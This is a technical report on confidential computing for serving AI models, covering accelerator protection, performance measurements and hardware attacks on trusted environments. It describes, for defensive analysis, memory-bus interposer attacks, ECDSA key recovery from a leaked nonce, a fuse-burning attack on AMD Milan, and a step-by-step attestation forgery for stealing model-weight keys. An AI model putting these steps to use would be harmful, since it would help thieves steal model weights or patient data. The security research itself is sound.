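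A zkSNARK does not hide the prompt from the server, because the machine that generates the proof needs both the prompt and the weights unencrypted. It hides the weights only from the people who check the proof. A server could save and sell every prompt and still produce valid proofs, because the proof covers only the calculation of the answer. A cloud administrator could also copy the weights from the prover's memory. Protecting the prompt or the weights still requires a trusted environment, and the prover would have to run inside it too.

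A future service could use an attested loader for every request and generate proofs for only a few. If the service secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in ten, checking 50 randomly chosen answers would miss the substitution about 0.5% of the time. The hospital would have to choose which answers to check after receiving them, because otherwise the service could use the cheaper model whenever it didn't expect a check.

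## How is the accelerator protected, and what does it cost in speed?

An attested loader can keep prompts and weights safe in its own memory, but the model's arithmetic happens on the accelerator, a separate chip with its own memory. The accelerator usually connects to the processor through PCIe, the standard connection for adding devices to a computer. The processor encrypts the loader's memory with a key that the accelerator doesn't have, so the weights, every prompt and every answer have to pass outside the loader's protected memory to travel between the two chips.

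Running the whole model on the processor would avoid the crossing, but it is slow. In *SpliTEE*, Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) found that a model with three billion weights took about 14 times as long to run in a trusted environment on the processor as on an unprotected GPU. It took 13 times as long on the same processor without protection, so almost all of the delay came from not using the GPU.

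The data also needs protection once it reaches the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that accelerators have performance counters and debugging features such as memory dumps. An attacker who could use these might read the hospital's record or learn something about it.

### Native and bridged accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to protecting the accelerator, each with two variants. An accelerator with *native* support is itself a trusted environment, with its own isolation, encryption and attestation. A *bridged* accelerator lacks those features or doesn't use them, so the processor's trusted environment has to treat the accelerator as an extension of itself.

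| Design | Who can read the data | What crosses to the accelerator unencrypted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native: only the accelerator decrypts | The accelerator | Nothing |
| Native: encrypted channel from the processor | The loader and the accelerator | Nothing |
| Bridged: hardware restricts access | The loader, the accelerator and anyone who can tap the connection | Prompts and weights; answers return the same way |
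| Bridged: the whole virtual machine is trusted | As above, plus all the software in the virtual machine | Prompts and weights; answers return the same way |

If only the accelerator can obtain the key, the processor only forwards ciphertext, and no program on it needs a trusted environment. The draft SL5 standard calls for an accelerator chip much like this. The chip would have to take over the loader's work, including attestation to the key service.

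The other native variant keeps the loader on the processor. The loader and the accelerator agree on a key. The loader then decrypts the hospital's record, re-encrypts it with that key and sends it to the accelerator. Because two trusted environments handle the record, the hospital needs good evidence that both are secure.

With a bridged accelerator, the record travels unencrypted, so it is safe only if no one else can access the path. The processor's hardware or the hypervisor might allow only the processor cores assigned to the trusted environment to communicate with the accelerator. It could also set up one-way memory, where the loader writes prompts into an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes answers into an area that only the trusted environment can read.

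Trusting the whole virtual machine is simpler, because anything attached to it is already inside the boundary. But it also means trusting more software, as does putting a whole serving engine inside the boundary.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that bridging is not fully secure. They also want memory encryption, isolation inside the accelerator and disabled debugging, which are demanding requirements for a chip not designed for confidential computing. Anthropic's 2025 loader, which passes data through the host's memory, is closest to the bridged approach, so Anthropic relied on its compute providers.

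Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device in their report and do not cover the links between accelerators. The largest models need several accelerators, so a system that serves them has to protect those links too.

### NVIDIA's confidential mode

The H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing, according to Biderman, Narayan and Ré, in *Mind the Trust Gap*. It follows the two-environment design, with a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor and a second trusted environment on the GPU. The hospital's record would reach the GPU in these steps:

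1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a private signing key into the GPU. NVIDIA says that software, firmware and the host never have access to it.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. NVIDIA's driver, which runs inside the confidential virtual machine, sends the GPU its firmware.
3. The driver and a small control processor on the GPU agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for secure communication with devices. They derive the session keys for all later transfers from this secret.
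4. A program in the virtual machine sends the GPU a challenge. The GPU returns a signed report of its firmware and settings, and the program checks it.
5. The driver encrypts the record with a session key and puts it in a *staging buffer*, an area of ordinary memory that the GPU can reach.
6. The GPU copies the ciphertext into its own memory and decrypts it. The answer returns the same way.

The host can access the staging buffer, but the buffer contains only ciphertext, and the encryption also detects changes. Commands that tell the GPU which program to run next are also encrypted in transit, which is important for speed.

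The check in the fourth step stops a malicious host from connecting the virtual machine to a program that imitates a GPU. Without it, the loader might send the weights to the imitation. In the check that Schambach and colleagues describe, the GPU creates an attestation key when it starts and signs the public half with its factory key. The program running the check then verifies much the same things as a key service would, using NVIDIA's records of revoked certificates and its list of correct measurements for that driver and firmware.

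A verifier can pass a GPU without checking all of its measurements. The open-source verifier that Schambach and colleagues used did not recognise some of the H200's measurements, so they skipped those. That was reasonable for timing the process, but a hospital that did the same would not know whether the parts of the GPU covered by the skipped measurements were in the right state.

Outsiders also have to infer much of the design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an independent security analysis, relies partly on NVIDIA's patents to describe what one of the GPU's security processors does. Batan Arachchige and colleagues likewise complain that specifications are scarce.

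Sources disagree about whether the GPU's memory is encrypted. Biderman and colleagues say that the H100 encrypts all the code and data on the chip, while Batan Arachchige and colleagues mention sources that say its memory is not encrypted. Schambach and colleagues say that the GPU blocks outside access to its memory and encrypts the channel to the processor, which fits the second account better. If that account is right, the record is readable in the GPU's memory, and only the block on outside access protects it.

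Confidential mode also switches off the features that worried Pattern Labs and Anthropic. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that NVIDIA's profiling tool could no longer trace programs on the GPU and that its fine-grained timers became unreliable, sometimes giving negative durations. NVIDIA restricts both deliberately because precise timings could reveal something about the data, but this leaves engineers with fewer tools for finding out why a confidential model is slow.

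Blackwell is the GPU generation after the H100 and H200. NVIDIA says its Blackwell machines, the HGX B200 and B300, support confidential computing across up to eight GPUs and encrypt traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between them. A model too large for one GPU can therefore be split across several while the intermediate results passing between them stay encrypted.

### Direct access to encrypted memory

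Data has to pass through the staging buffer because the processor doesn't let outside devices such as the GPU read a confidential virtual machine's protected memory. A newer standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), would remove the need for the buffer. The virtual machine would check a device and admit it to the trusted environment. The device could then read and write the protected memory directly, and encryption would protect the data on the connection.

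TDISP requires support from both the processor and the device. Intel's processor support is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Schambach and colleagues wrote in 2026 that NVIDIA did not yet support either on its confidential GPUs. Asad and Grunseid reported that the necessary hardware and drivers were not yet shipping for their combination of Intel processors and B200 GPUs.

Direct access would help most when a model runs on several machines. Normally, a network card can read a GPU's memory without involving the processor. Confidential mode blocks this, so data have to travel from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor, and then to the second GPU.

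Some large services use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate the answers, so they must move the KV cache between the groups for every request. Asad and Grunseid expect this to be harder in confidential mode, but they did not measure it. The published tests cover at most one machine, so this gap matters for a company like Anthropic.

Graphcore's IPUs also have native support, according to Schambach and colleagues. Their examples don't include Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium, though the list may not be complete. Amazon's claim, mentioned at the start, that operators have no access to the chips in its newest hardware doesn't establish whether data is encrypted on its way to the chips or whether the chips can attest to their own state. A model owner would need to know both before treating such a chip as a trusted environment in its own right.

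### Sending disguised data to an untrusted GPU

A third approach is to leave the GPU untrusted and disguise the data it receives. Talaria, from the first section, does this by masking a model's intermediate numbers, and SpliTEE uses the same arithmetic. In an example with single numbers, if the secret is 2, the mask is 50 and the weight is 3, the GPU receives 52 and returns 156. The trusted environment has already computed the mask's contribution, 150, and subtracts it to get the correct answer, 6.

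The trick works only for multiplications by the weights, so the trusted environment still has to do the rest of the model's calculations itself. It also needs a large store of single-use masks prepared in advance.

Designers have to choose what kind of mask to add. Slalom, a 2019 system by Tramèr and Boneh, converts the numbers to integers in a fixed range and adds a random mask, wrapping around to the start if the sum passes the end. The masked number is equally likely to be any integer in the range, so it gives the GPU no information about the original. But converting to integers loses accuracy. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted Slalom to a language model, none of the adapted model's 100 answers matched the ordinary model's word for word.

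SpliTEE keeps the model's usual floating-point numbers and adds random noise to them. Too little noise would let the GPU's owner work out the prompt, but too much reduces accuracy because the computer rounds the results. With three significant digits, for example, 1.23 + 500 becomes 501, and subtracting 500 leaves 1 instead of 1.23.

Batan Arachchige and colleagues set the amount of noise using *differential privacy*, a mathematical method for limiting what an observer can learn from noisy data. For each operation, they calculate Δ, an upper limit on how much replacing one token could change the numbers sent to the GPU. They add noise with a standard deviation of Δ/ε, so a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. The table shows how often SpliTEE's answers were identical to the ordinary model's, over 100 prompts and 200 tokens per answer.

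| ε | Identical answers |
| --- | --- |
| About 0.08 (it varied with the length of the prompt) | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 98% |
| 10 | 100% |

Even at the strictest setting, the answers stayed close in meaning to the originals, with an average similarity score of 96%. An answer that differs by a few words may still be good, but a hospital would want to check that the differences never changed a stated dose or allergy.

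The privacy is weaker than these values of ε suggest. In this form of differential privacy, ε is roughly the distance, in standard deviations, between the distributions of data the GPU might receive for two different inputs. This distance grows as the GPU receives more tokens, reaching √n × ε for a prompt of n tokens. At ε = 1, a prompt of 100 tokens gives a distance of 10 standard deviations, so the two distributions hardly overlap.

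That total covers only one masked operation. The tested model sends 169 operations to the GPU on each pass, six in each of its 28 layers and one at the end. If each operation used separate noise at ε = 1, the total for the same prompt could approach √(100 × 169) = 130 before the model writes anything. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover the repeated operations, because covering them would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

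They rely instead on an experiment in which they trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the numbers that the GPU receives. Without noise, the reconstructed prompts had a similarity score of about 80% with the originals. With noise at ε = 1, the score fell to about 5%, no better than for an unrelated prompt.

This is encouraging, but the attack was not a very demanding test. The attack also failed at ε = 1,000, where the noise is a thousand times smaller and the mathematical guarantee is meaningless. It succeeded only at ε = 2,500. The attacker had trained on just 1,800 prompts, and a better-funded attacker might succeed despite much more noise.

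SpliTEE was about 8.4 times slower than an unprotected GPU, while a trusted environment working alone was 14 times slower. It assumes that the GPU's owner knows the weights and performs every calculation honestly. Slalom can detect incorrect results from the GPU with the same kind of random check described for matrix multiplication in the previous section, but SpliTEE has no such check.

TwinShield, another system in this group, is designed to hide the weights as well. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that it protects some operations with an improvised mix of scaling and shuffling that has no security proof. For now, disguised data could help a hospital that wants private answers from a small model and has no access to a confidential GPU, but a model owner that distrusts its cloud provider needs a confidential GPU.

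### What the measurements found

Confidential GPUs are far faster than this, but published estimates of the slowdown range from almost nothing to well over a third of normal speed. The main measure is *throughput*, the number of tokens or requests a machine handles per second.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, the company whose key-release system was described earlier. They ran each test twice on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, using the same disks, model and GPUs and changing only whether the confidential protections were on. NVIDIA made a similar comparison on its newer HGX B300 with a model of 397 billion weights, and claims that confidential inference runs at up to 98% of normal speed.

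*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports that confidential mode lowered total throughput by 17.7% for Mistral-7B, which has seven billion weights, and by 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion. The tests ran on a machine with a single H100, rented from Google Cloud.

Wang and colleagues calculated both percentages by dividing the lost throughput by the confidential speed, not the normal speed. Mistral's throughput fell from 1,459 tokens per second to 1,239, a loss of 219 after rounding, which is 17.7% of the confidential speed but 15.0% of the normal speed. Qwen's loss is 17.5% of its normal speed. The published percentages are still useful because they show how much extra capacity a company would need to make up for the loss.

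In tests on an H200, Schambach and colleagues report a throughput overhead of 62.8% for one request at a time and 35.0% for 64. They too seem to have divided by the confidential speed, which would explain why the time between tokens rose by a similar 35.2% at 64 requests. The next table converts both studies' results to the share of normal throughput lost, and gives the other figures as reported.

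| Test | GPU | Model size (weights) | Throughput lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 3 billion | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | One H100 | 32 billion | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 billion | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 30 billion | 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | About 39% for one request, 26% for 64 |
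| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | One B200 | 8 billion | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | One B200 | 72 billion | Under 1% in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | About 3% |
| NVIDIA, adapted software | HGX B300 | 397 billion | 1.0% to 7.5% |

Throughput averaged about 96% of normal across the 14 combinations of prompt length and load in NVIDIA's post, which is a small loss. Only two combinations reached the 98% in NVIDIA's "up to 98%" claim.

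The waiting times in the H100 study warrant more caution. Wang and colleagues report that confidential mode increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. But their figures imply that the machine finished about 1.5 Mistral requests per second while 10 arrived. The wait averaged 280 seconds even without protection, and requests must have spent most of that time in a queue. A hospital using a service with enough machines would have a far shorter wait.

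Their other experiment is a better guide to capacity. They kept a fixed number of requests in progress and raised that number until throughput stopped improving. Qwen's throughput levelled off at 0.84 requests per second with 32 requests in progress in confidential mode, and at 1.01 with 40 in progress without it. A company that measured the slowdown under light load could therefore buy too few machines.

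### Why the results differ

Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculated about as fast as usual. The slowdown came from communication, and the amount of communication depends on the model's size, the serving software and the number of GPUs.

Commands are one source of delay. To produce each token, the processor sends the GPU a long series of commands, each of which starts a small program. Sending one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, an increase of about 12. In a test of vLLM with a nine-billion-weight model, the processor sent about 185 commands for each step, in which the model wrote one token for each of eight requests. That adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds:

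185 × 12 microseconds = 2,220 microseconds

The measured step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it, a difference of 2.28 milliseconds. The close match is good evidence that the commands caused most of the delay in this test.

A fixed delay matters less when the GPU has more to do. If a larger model needed 40 milliseconds for each step, the same 2.28 milliseconds would add less than 6%. Processing more requests at once, in larger batches, helps for the same reason. Recording the whole series of commands and sending it as one, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, also helps. In a simplified test with 181 commands per step, a graph cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

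This may also explain why the H100 results seem to conflict. Biderman and colleagues found almost no slowdown for their largest model, while Wang and colleagues found a greater slowdown for Qwen3-30B-A3B than for the smaller Mistral-7B. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about three billion of its 30 billion weights for each token, so it does less arithmetic per token than Mistral-7B.

Copying each new token back to the processor causes another delay. Serving software normally does this while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the copy goes through the staging buffer and the standard software has to wait for it. With 64 requests in progress, the throughput of an eight-billion-weight model fell from 11,137 tokens per second to 6,805, and the GPU was idle more of the time.

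Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker so the GPU no longer had to wait. They measured slowdowns of under 1% on a 72-billion-weight model, which would have lost less speed even without this change. But they also report that the change cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection. Much of the slowdown a company sees may therefore depend on which version of its serving software it has installed.

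Waiting for copies could also explain why studies differ on the effect of batch size. Schambach and colleagues found that larger batches reduced the slowdown, as expected if they spread the fixed delay for commands over more work. Biderman and colleagues found that batches of 32 or more increased the slowdown, and the eight-billion-weight model on the B200 lost slightly more speed as its load rose. Larger batches don't help software that stops for every copy.

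When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink connections between them slows it further. Encryption reduced the speed of direct copies between GPUs by 11% to 18%. These transfers can delay inference because each GPU often computes only part of a layer, and the GPUs must combine their results before the next layer can start. The effect is greatest while the model processes the prompt, because the GPUs exchange results for all its tokens at once. When the model generates its response, they exchange results for one token per request at a time.

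Throughput therefore falls more when prompts are long and answers are short. On eight B200s, with 1,024-token prompts, the 229-billion-weight model lost 14.4% of its throughput with 256-token answers and about 3% with 2,048-token answers. The hospital's summaries are closer to the short-answer case.

Using fewer GPUs for each layer can reduce the loss. With four B200s instead of eight, the same model lost 1.5% on the longer answers and delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput. Another option is to give each GPU different requests to handle during attention, the step in which the model relates tokens to each other. A 397-billion-weight model arranged this way lost 1.9% with 32,000-token prompts and 256-token answers.

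For a company with Blackwell GPUs and adapted software, a speed loss of 1% to 8% seems a fair estimate for most work, and up to about 15% for short answers. The estimate rests on tests by two companies that sell confidential computing. Asad and Grunseid make their tests easier to believe by publishing bad results as well as good ones and showing what caused them. On an H100 or H200 with ordinary software, a loss of 15% to 40% is more realistic for small models. None of these tests used Rubin, NVIDIA's generation after Blackwell, or a TPU or Trainium, so the estimates don't carry over to those chips.

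### Starting up and loading the weights

Biderman and colleagues found that attesting the processor and GPU added two to six seconds to the start of each chat, partly because the evidence had to be sent to Microsoft's and NVIDIA's checking services. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once, before the first request, so it need not slow later ones.

Loading the weights takes longer because they must all pass through the encrypted connection. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second from the processor to one GPU in some tests and 3.5 GB per second in another, compared with 51.6 GB per second without protection. Their software used only one processor core to encrypt the data for each GPU. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the speed fell to 5.4 GB per second.

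The 1 TB model from the section on keys would put 125 GB on each of eight B200s. If all eight loaded their shares at the same time, the transfer would take:

- 125 ÷ 51.6 ≈ 2.4 seconds without protection
- 125 ÷ 10 = 12.5 seconds at the faster confidential speed
- 125 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 36 seconds at the slower one

Reading the weights from storage and decrypting them with the owner's key would add time. A delay of half a minute is trivial for a service that loads one model and runs it for weeks, but it matters more for a company that keeps many models in storage and swaps them in when customers ask. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found swapping was slower in confidential mode.

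The same slow connection affects services that save GPU memory by moving old KV caches, or rarely used parts of a model, to the processor's memory. Fetching them back could take several times as long in confidential mode, so Asad and Grunseid advise keeping the weights and the cache on the GPU. On a B200 with 183 GB of usable memory, confidential mode itself reserves only 0.7 GB.

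## Can the hardware protection be broken?

Attested loaders and confidential GPUs depend on a processor that hides its memory from the host and signs only true reports about the software it runs. In autumn 2025, university researchers defeated both protections on current server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment, although they had to open the server. In May 2026, another team used software alone to steal the secret behind AMD's attestation on an older generation of chips.

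These attacks target three products. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

### Attacks on the memory bus

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into slots near the processor, and the wires connecting the modules to the processor form the *memory bus*. The processor encrypts a trusted environment's data before sending it over the bus, so someone who taps the wires should see only ciphertext. The three attacks published in autumn 2025 (Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail) each use an *interposer*, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

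Server processors encrypt memory in a way that helps the attacker. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, explains that the ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the physical address. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the bus twice. Suppose a program writes the values 3, 9, 3 and 3 to one address. Someone watching the bus might see:

- 81, 46, 81, 81 with this kind of encryption
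- 81, 07, 62, 95 if the encryption also changed with every write

In the first case, the observer can tell that three of the four values are equal. If they know from the program's code that the first value was 3, they know the third and fourth are also 3. By collecting more known values, they can build a dictionary that translates ciphertext into data without finding the encryption key.

A dictionary works only for data with few possible values. A 256-bit signing key has far too many, but programs often use a key in small pieces. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference summary of TEE.fail, describes an attack on the calculation that signs an attestation. The signing program picks a secret random number k and works through it a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a short table at each step. Four bits at a time would require a table of 16 entries and 64 fetches for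 a 256-bit k. The researchers recorded the ciphertexts as the program filled the table, then recognised each entry when the program used it.

Knowing k is enough to calculate the signing key. In the usual scheme, ECDSA, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s, related by

s = (z + r × d) ÷ k

where z is a hash of the signed document, d is the private key, and all the arithmetic is modulo a fixed large prime. Whoever receives the document knows r, s and z. Someone who also knows k can rearrange the equation to find d:

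d = (s × k − z) ÷ r

The researchers therefore needed to watch the machine sign only once.

An earlier study had put the cost of tapping a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand measuring equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. Their interposer could watch only one of the server's many memory channels, so they also needed control of the operating system to alter the kernel and put the data they wanted on that channel. This is a small additional requirement, because the threat model for confidential inference already assumes the attacker controls the host.

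The researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. The keys came from *constant-time* code, which programmers often use to protect keys because it takes the same time whatever the key is. It didn't stop this attack, which relies on the values in memory, not on timing.

WireTap was an earlier attack by some of the researchers behind TEE.fail. Underhill (2025) reports in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that it took keys from the traffic of DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5. TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5.

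Battering RAM also redirects data, using an interposer that changes the electrical signals so that two addresses lead to the same place in memory. The attacker can then use one address to reach data that the processor protects at the other. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, this let the researchers read and change SGX memory freely and falsify the attestation of AMD virtual machines. The processor didn't detect the attack because its encryption didn't check whether data had been altered or replaced with an older copy.

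The same team had earlier built BadRAM, which made a memory module report twice its real size. The equipment cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. Battering RAM gets past the startup checks because its interposer can behave normally until the machine is running.

Neither Intel nor AMD treated the new attacks as flaws to repair. Intel said that WireTap and Battering RAM were outside the protection its memory encryption offers, and that it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel did not change that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

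| Attack | Access | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battering RAM | Inside the server | Under $50 | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon; AMD with SEV-SNP | SGX memory in readable form; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | Inside the server | About $1,000 | 3rd Gen Intel Xeon | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Inside the server, plus control of its operating system | Under $1,000 | 4th and 5th Gen Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

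### Intel, AMD and NVIDIA attestation after TEE.fail

SGX and TDX both rely on a small Intel program that holds a *provisioning certification key*. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. Chuang and colleagues extracted it from a machine with the status "UpToDate", which means Intel's attestation service found nothing wrong with the machine. They could then sign a report for any software on any computer, even one without a trusted environment.

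The result for AMD is narrower. According to a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both Intel and AMD machines. In their own summary, the researchers claim only that they extracted keys belonging to a program inside an AMD virtual machine. The difference probably comes from where the chips keep their keys. Intel's attestation key passes through main memory, where an interposer can observe it, while AMD signs reports in a separate security processor. An attacker with an interposer could still read an AMD loader's secrets, but would need another method to forge AMD's signature.

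The researchers got two applications to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer alongside a forged Intel report, and did not break into NVIDIA's GPU itself. Both applications were built on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines, and one was a front end for a language model.

The trick works because a GPU's report proves only that a real GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. Trusted software on the processor normally confirms that the report comes from the GPU it is using, but a forged processor report hides the fact that this software is missing. Tying both reports to the same challenge, as the Weight Custody Manifest does, might not be enough, because an attacker could rent a confidential GPU and have it sign the challenge.

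### A false loader with a real signature

Suppose a model owner's key service accepts a report from any genuine Intel server. A thief could obtain the key to the weights like this:

1. The thief buys a suitable server and extracts its attestation key at home.
2. They write an ordinary program that imitates the loader, and copy the real loader's measurement, which the owner may have published.
3. The program asks the key service for the data key and receives a fresh challenge.
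4. The thief puts the challenge, the copied measurement and their own public key into a report, and signs it with the stolen key.
5. Every check succeeds, so the key service encrypts the data key for the thief.

The real loader never runs, so writing and reviewing its code carefully doesn't prevent this attack. The thief can decrypt any stolen copy of the encrypted weights. The thief could also use a similar report to trick the hospital's software into encrypting patient records in a way the thief can decrypt, but would first have to redirect the hospital's connection.

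Even if the owner runs the loader on 10,000 well-guarded servers, a thief can use a server of the same type somewhere else, because the key service trusts every server of that type in the world. A service that trusts only one cloud firm's machines would be harder to fool, as long as it checks which machine sent the report.

A thief with access to one of the owner's servers doesn't need to forge anything. Chuang and colleagues showed this on Secret, a blockchain network whose machines all share one master key inside SGX. They extracted a key from a single machine's trusted environment, used it to obtain the master key, and could then read the whole network's confidential data. A group of loaders that share one data key has the same weakness. Giving each machine its own data key and its own encrypted copy of the weights would not solve the problem, because every copy contains the complete model.

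### Attacks that need only software

An attacker who never enters the data centre would have to use a flaw in the chip or its firmware. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes one in AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. The attack needs no special equipment, but the attacker must have full control of the host and be able to change the firmware stored on the motherboard. In many servers, an administrator can change that firmware remotely.

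The attack defeats a scheme that AMD designed for old, flawed firmware. Each firmware release has a security version number, and each chip has a root secret stored in *fuses*, tiny components that can change permanently from 0 to 1. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the root secret again and again, and gives the firmware only the result. Newer firmware receives a value that the chip has hashed fewer times. Slightly simplified, the number of hashes is 255 minus the version:

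- version 7 receives the secret after 248 hashes
- version 8 receives it after 247

Firmware with version 8's value can hash it once to get version 7's, but nobody can reverse the hash to get version 8's value from version 7's. An attacker who takes over version 7 therefore can't sign a report as version 8. But someone who has the root secret can calculate the value for every version.

Shen and Qin first used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD had blocked that code from reading the fuses that store the chip's secret, but it could still burn them. Burning a bit changes the secret, and the key that the chip derives from it after the next restart, only if the bit was 0. An attacker can therefore recover the whole secret by trying all 256 bits and checking the derived key each time, which would take about 21 hours at five minutes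 a restart. Shen and Qin also found a faster attack that uses firmware signed by the attacker with version number 255. The chip accepts this firmware and gives it the root secret without hashing it.

AMD replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the attack depends on a flaw that was already public. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced version numbers so that the owner of a virtual machine could trust updated firmware even after an attacker had exploited an older release, and Shen and Qin showed that the owner can't do so on Milan chips. Requiring the latest firmware doesn't protect a key service, because a thief with the root secret can sign as the latest firmware. The model owner's safest choice is to refuse all reports from Milan chips.

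Most software attacks on AMD's virtual machines have been easier to repair. Shen and Qin describe several, which fall into a few groups:

- In Heckler and WeSee, the hypervisor sends the virtual machine false interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and deal with an event. The machine's own code for handling them then damages its data or opens it to the attacker.
- CacheWarp makes the processor discard recent changes to memory, so that a program continues with old values.
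- RMPocalypse and Fabricked interfere with the chip while it is still setting up its protections.
- EntrySign exploits a weak cryptographic check on updates to *microcode*, the low-level instructions inside the processor. An attacker can load altered microcode and change how the processor behaves.

Another attack, BadAML, uses the tables that the host gives every virtual machine to describe its hardware. The launch measurement leaves out these tables, which can contain small programs. An attacker can use one of these programs to run code in the virtual machine's kernel, and the attestation still looks correct. A loader's developers can protect against this by measuring the tables or refusing to run the programs in them.

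Intel's TDX has had similar problems. Unmitigated Risk lists Heckler and another attack, TDXdown, against it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites TDXploit, which interrupts a virtual machine after each instruction and monitors its use of the processor's cache. This can reveal secrets if a program's behaviour depends on them. For example, if a program did an extra multiplication for every 1 in a key, an observer who could see each step could read the key.

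Some attacks of this type targeted AI models. Unmitigated Risk's timeline includes HyperTheft, which extracted weights by tracking changes to ciphertext in memory. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, which recovered a protected neural network's input in a similar way. AMD's newer processors can hide ciphertext from the hypervisor, which blocks the software version of this attack. TEE.fail read the ciphertext from the bus, where this protection has no effect.

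Model weights on a confidential GPU are less exposed to these attacks because they are in the GPU's memory most of the time. On an H100, that memory is in the same sealed package as the chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. The prompts, the data key and the loader's private key still pass through the CPU.

### Should a chip resist physical attack?

The vendors' position has a reasonable basis. Intel said in a 2021 paper that its new memory encryption would offer limited secrecy against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. It designed these processors for data centres, where guards and locked cages keep most people away from the machines. A hospital that mainly fears hackers or a curious administrator still gains a lot from such a chip.

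But this position leaves customers dependent on the cloud provider they wanted protection from. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users of trusted environments "must ensure they trust their cloud". People with access to the building are among the most likely to steal a leading model's weights. KU Leuven, one of the two universities behind Battering RAM, says that attackers could realistically reach a server's motherboard through maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

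Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, makes a similar argument about treaties between states. Cameras and locked cages ordinarily deter a rogue employee, but a government that owns the data centre can work on the machines for as long as it likes, and stealing keys from the memory bus would be one of its easier options. A foreign intelligence service wouldn't usually own the building, but it might recruit someone who works there or intercept a server during delivery.

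Intel's and AMD's trusted environments do not meet RAND's requirements for weights that need SL4 protection, because RAND requires environments that withstand physical attack and both companies say theirs do not. The Confidential Computing Consortium's looser standard, that an attack should not be worth its cost, also looks hard to meet. The equipment costs less than a good laptop, so the only serious expense is getting physical access to a machine.

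The answer is different again when the model runs in a customer's own building, because the customer owns the data and is one of the parties that the weights must stay hidden from. Intel or AMD memory encryption would be a poor basis for this arrangement. Amazon's version relies on Amazon's own hardware, so these attacks are not evidence for or against its claims.

### Updates and revocation

Updates can fix most of the software flaws. AMD fixed CacheWarp, EntrySign and several others with new firmware or microcode and raised the version number. The owner also has to make the key service reject the old version, or an attacker can reinstall it to exploit the flaw.

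Updates can't fix the bus attacks. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode could not change the memory encryption in existing processors.

Revoking a stolen key can only work after someone discovers the theft, and a thief who used the key just once, to obtain the weights, might never be detected. Sakurai points out that even after a theft is discovered, the chip maker still has to receive a report and act on it. A model owner can react faster by keeping its own list of machines.

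### Accepting only known machines

Such a list of approved processors is the most useful defence available now. Every processor has a unique identifier, which the chip maker's certificate ties to its attestation key. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs a server signs a certificate for that identifier. The key service checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the organisation has signed a certificate for the processor's identifier. In the example above, the thief's stolen key would belong to a processor that isn't on the list, so the false loader would receive nothing.

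Sakurai compares this with three other ways to tie an attestation to a place or an owner.

| Method | Who can vouch for a machine | Works with | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's VLEK, a signing key issued to a cloud firm | Cloud firms registered with AMD | AMD | Others apparently can't use it |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | Any owner | Intel | One vendor |
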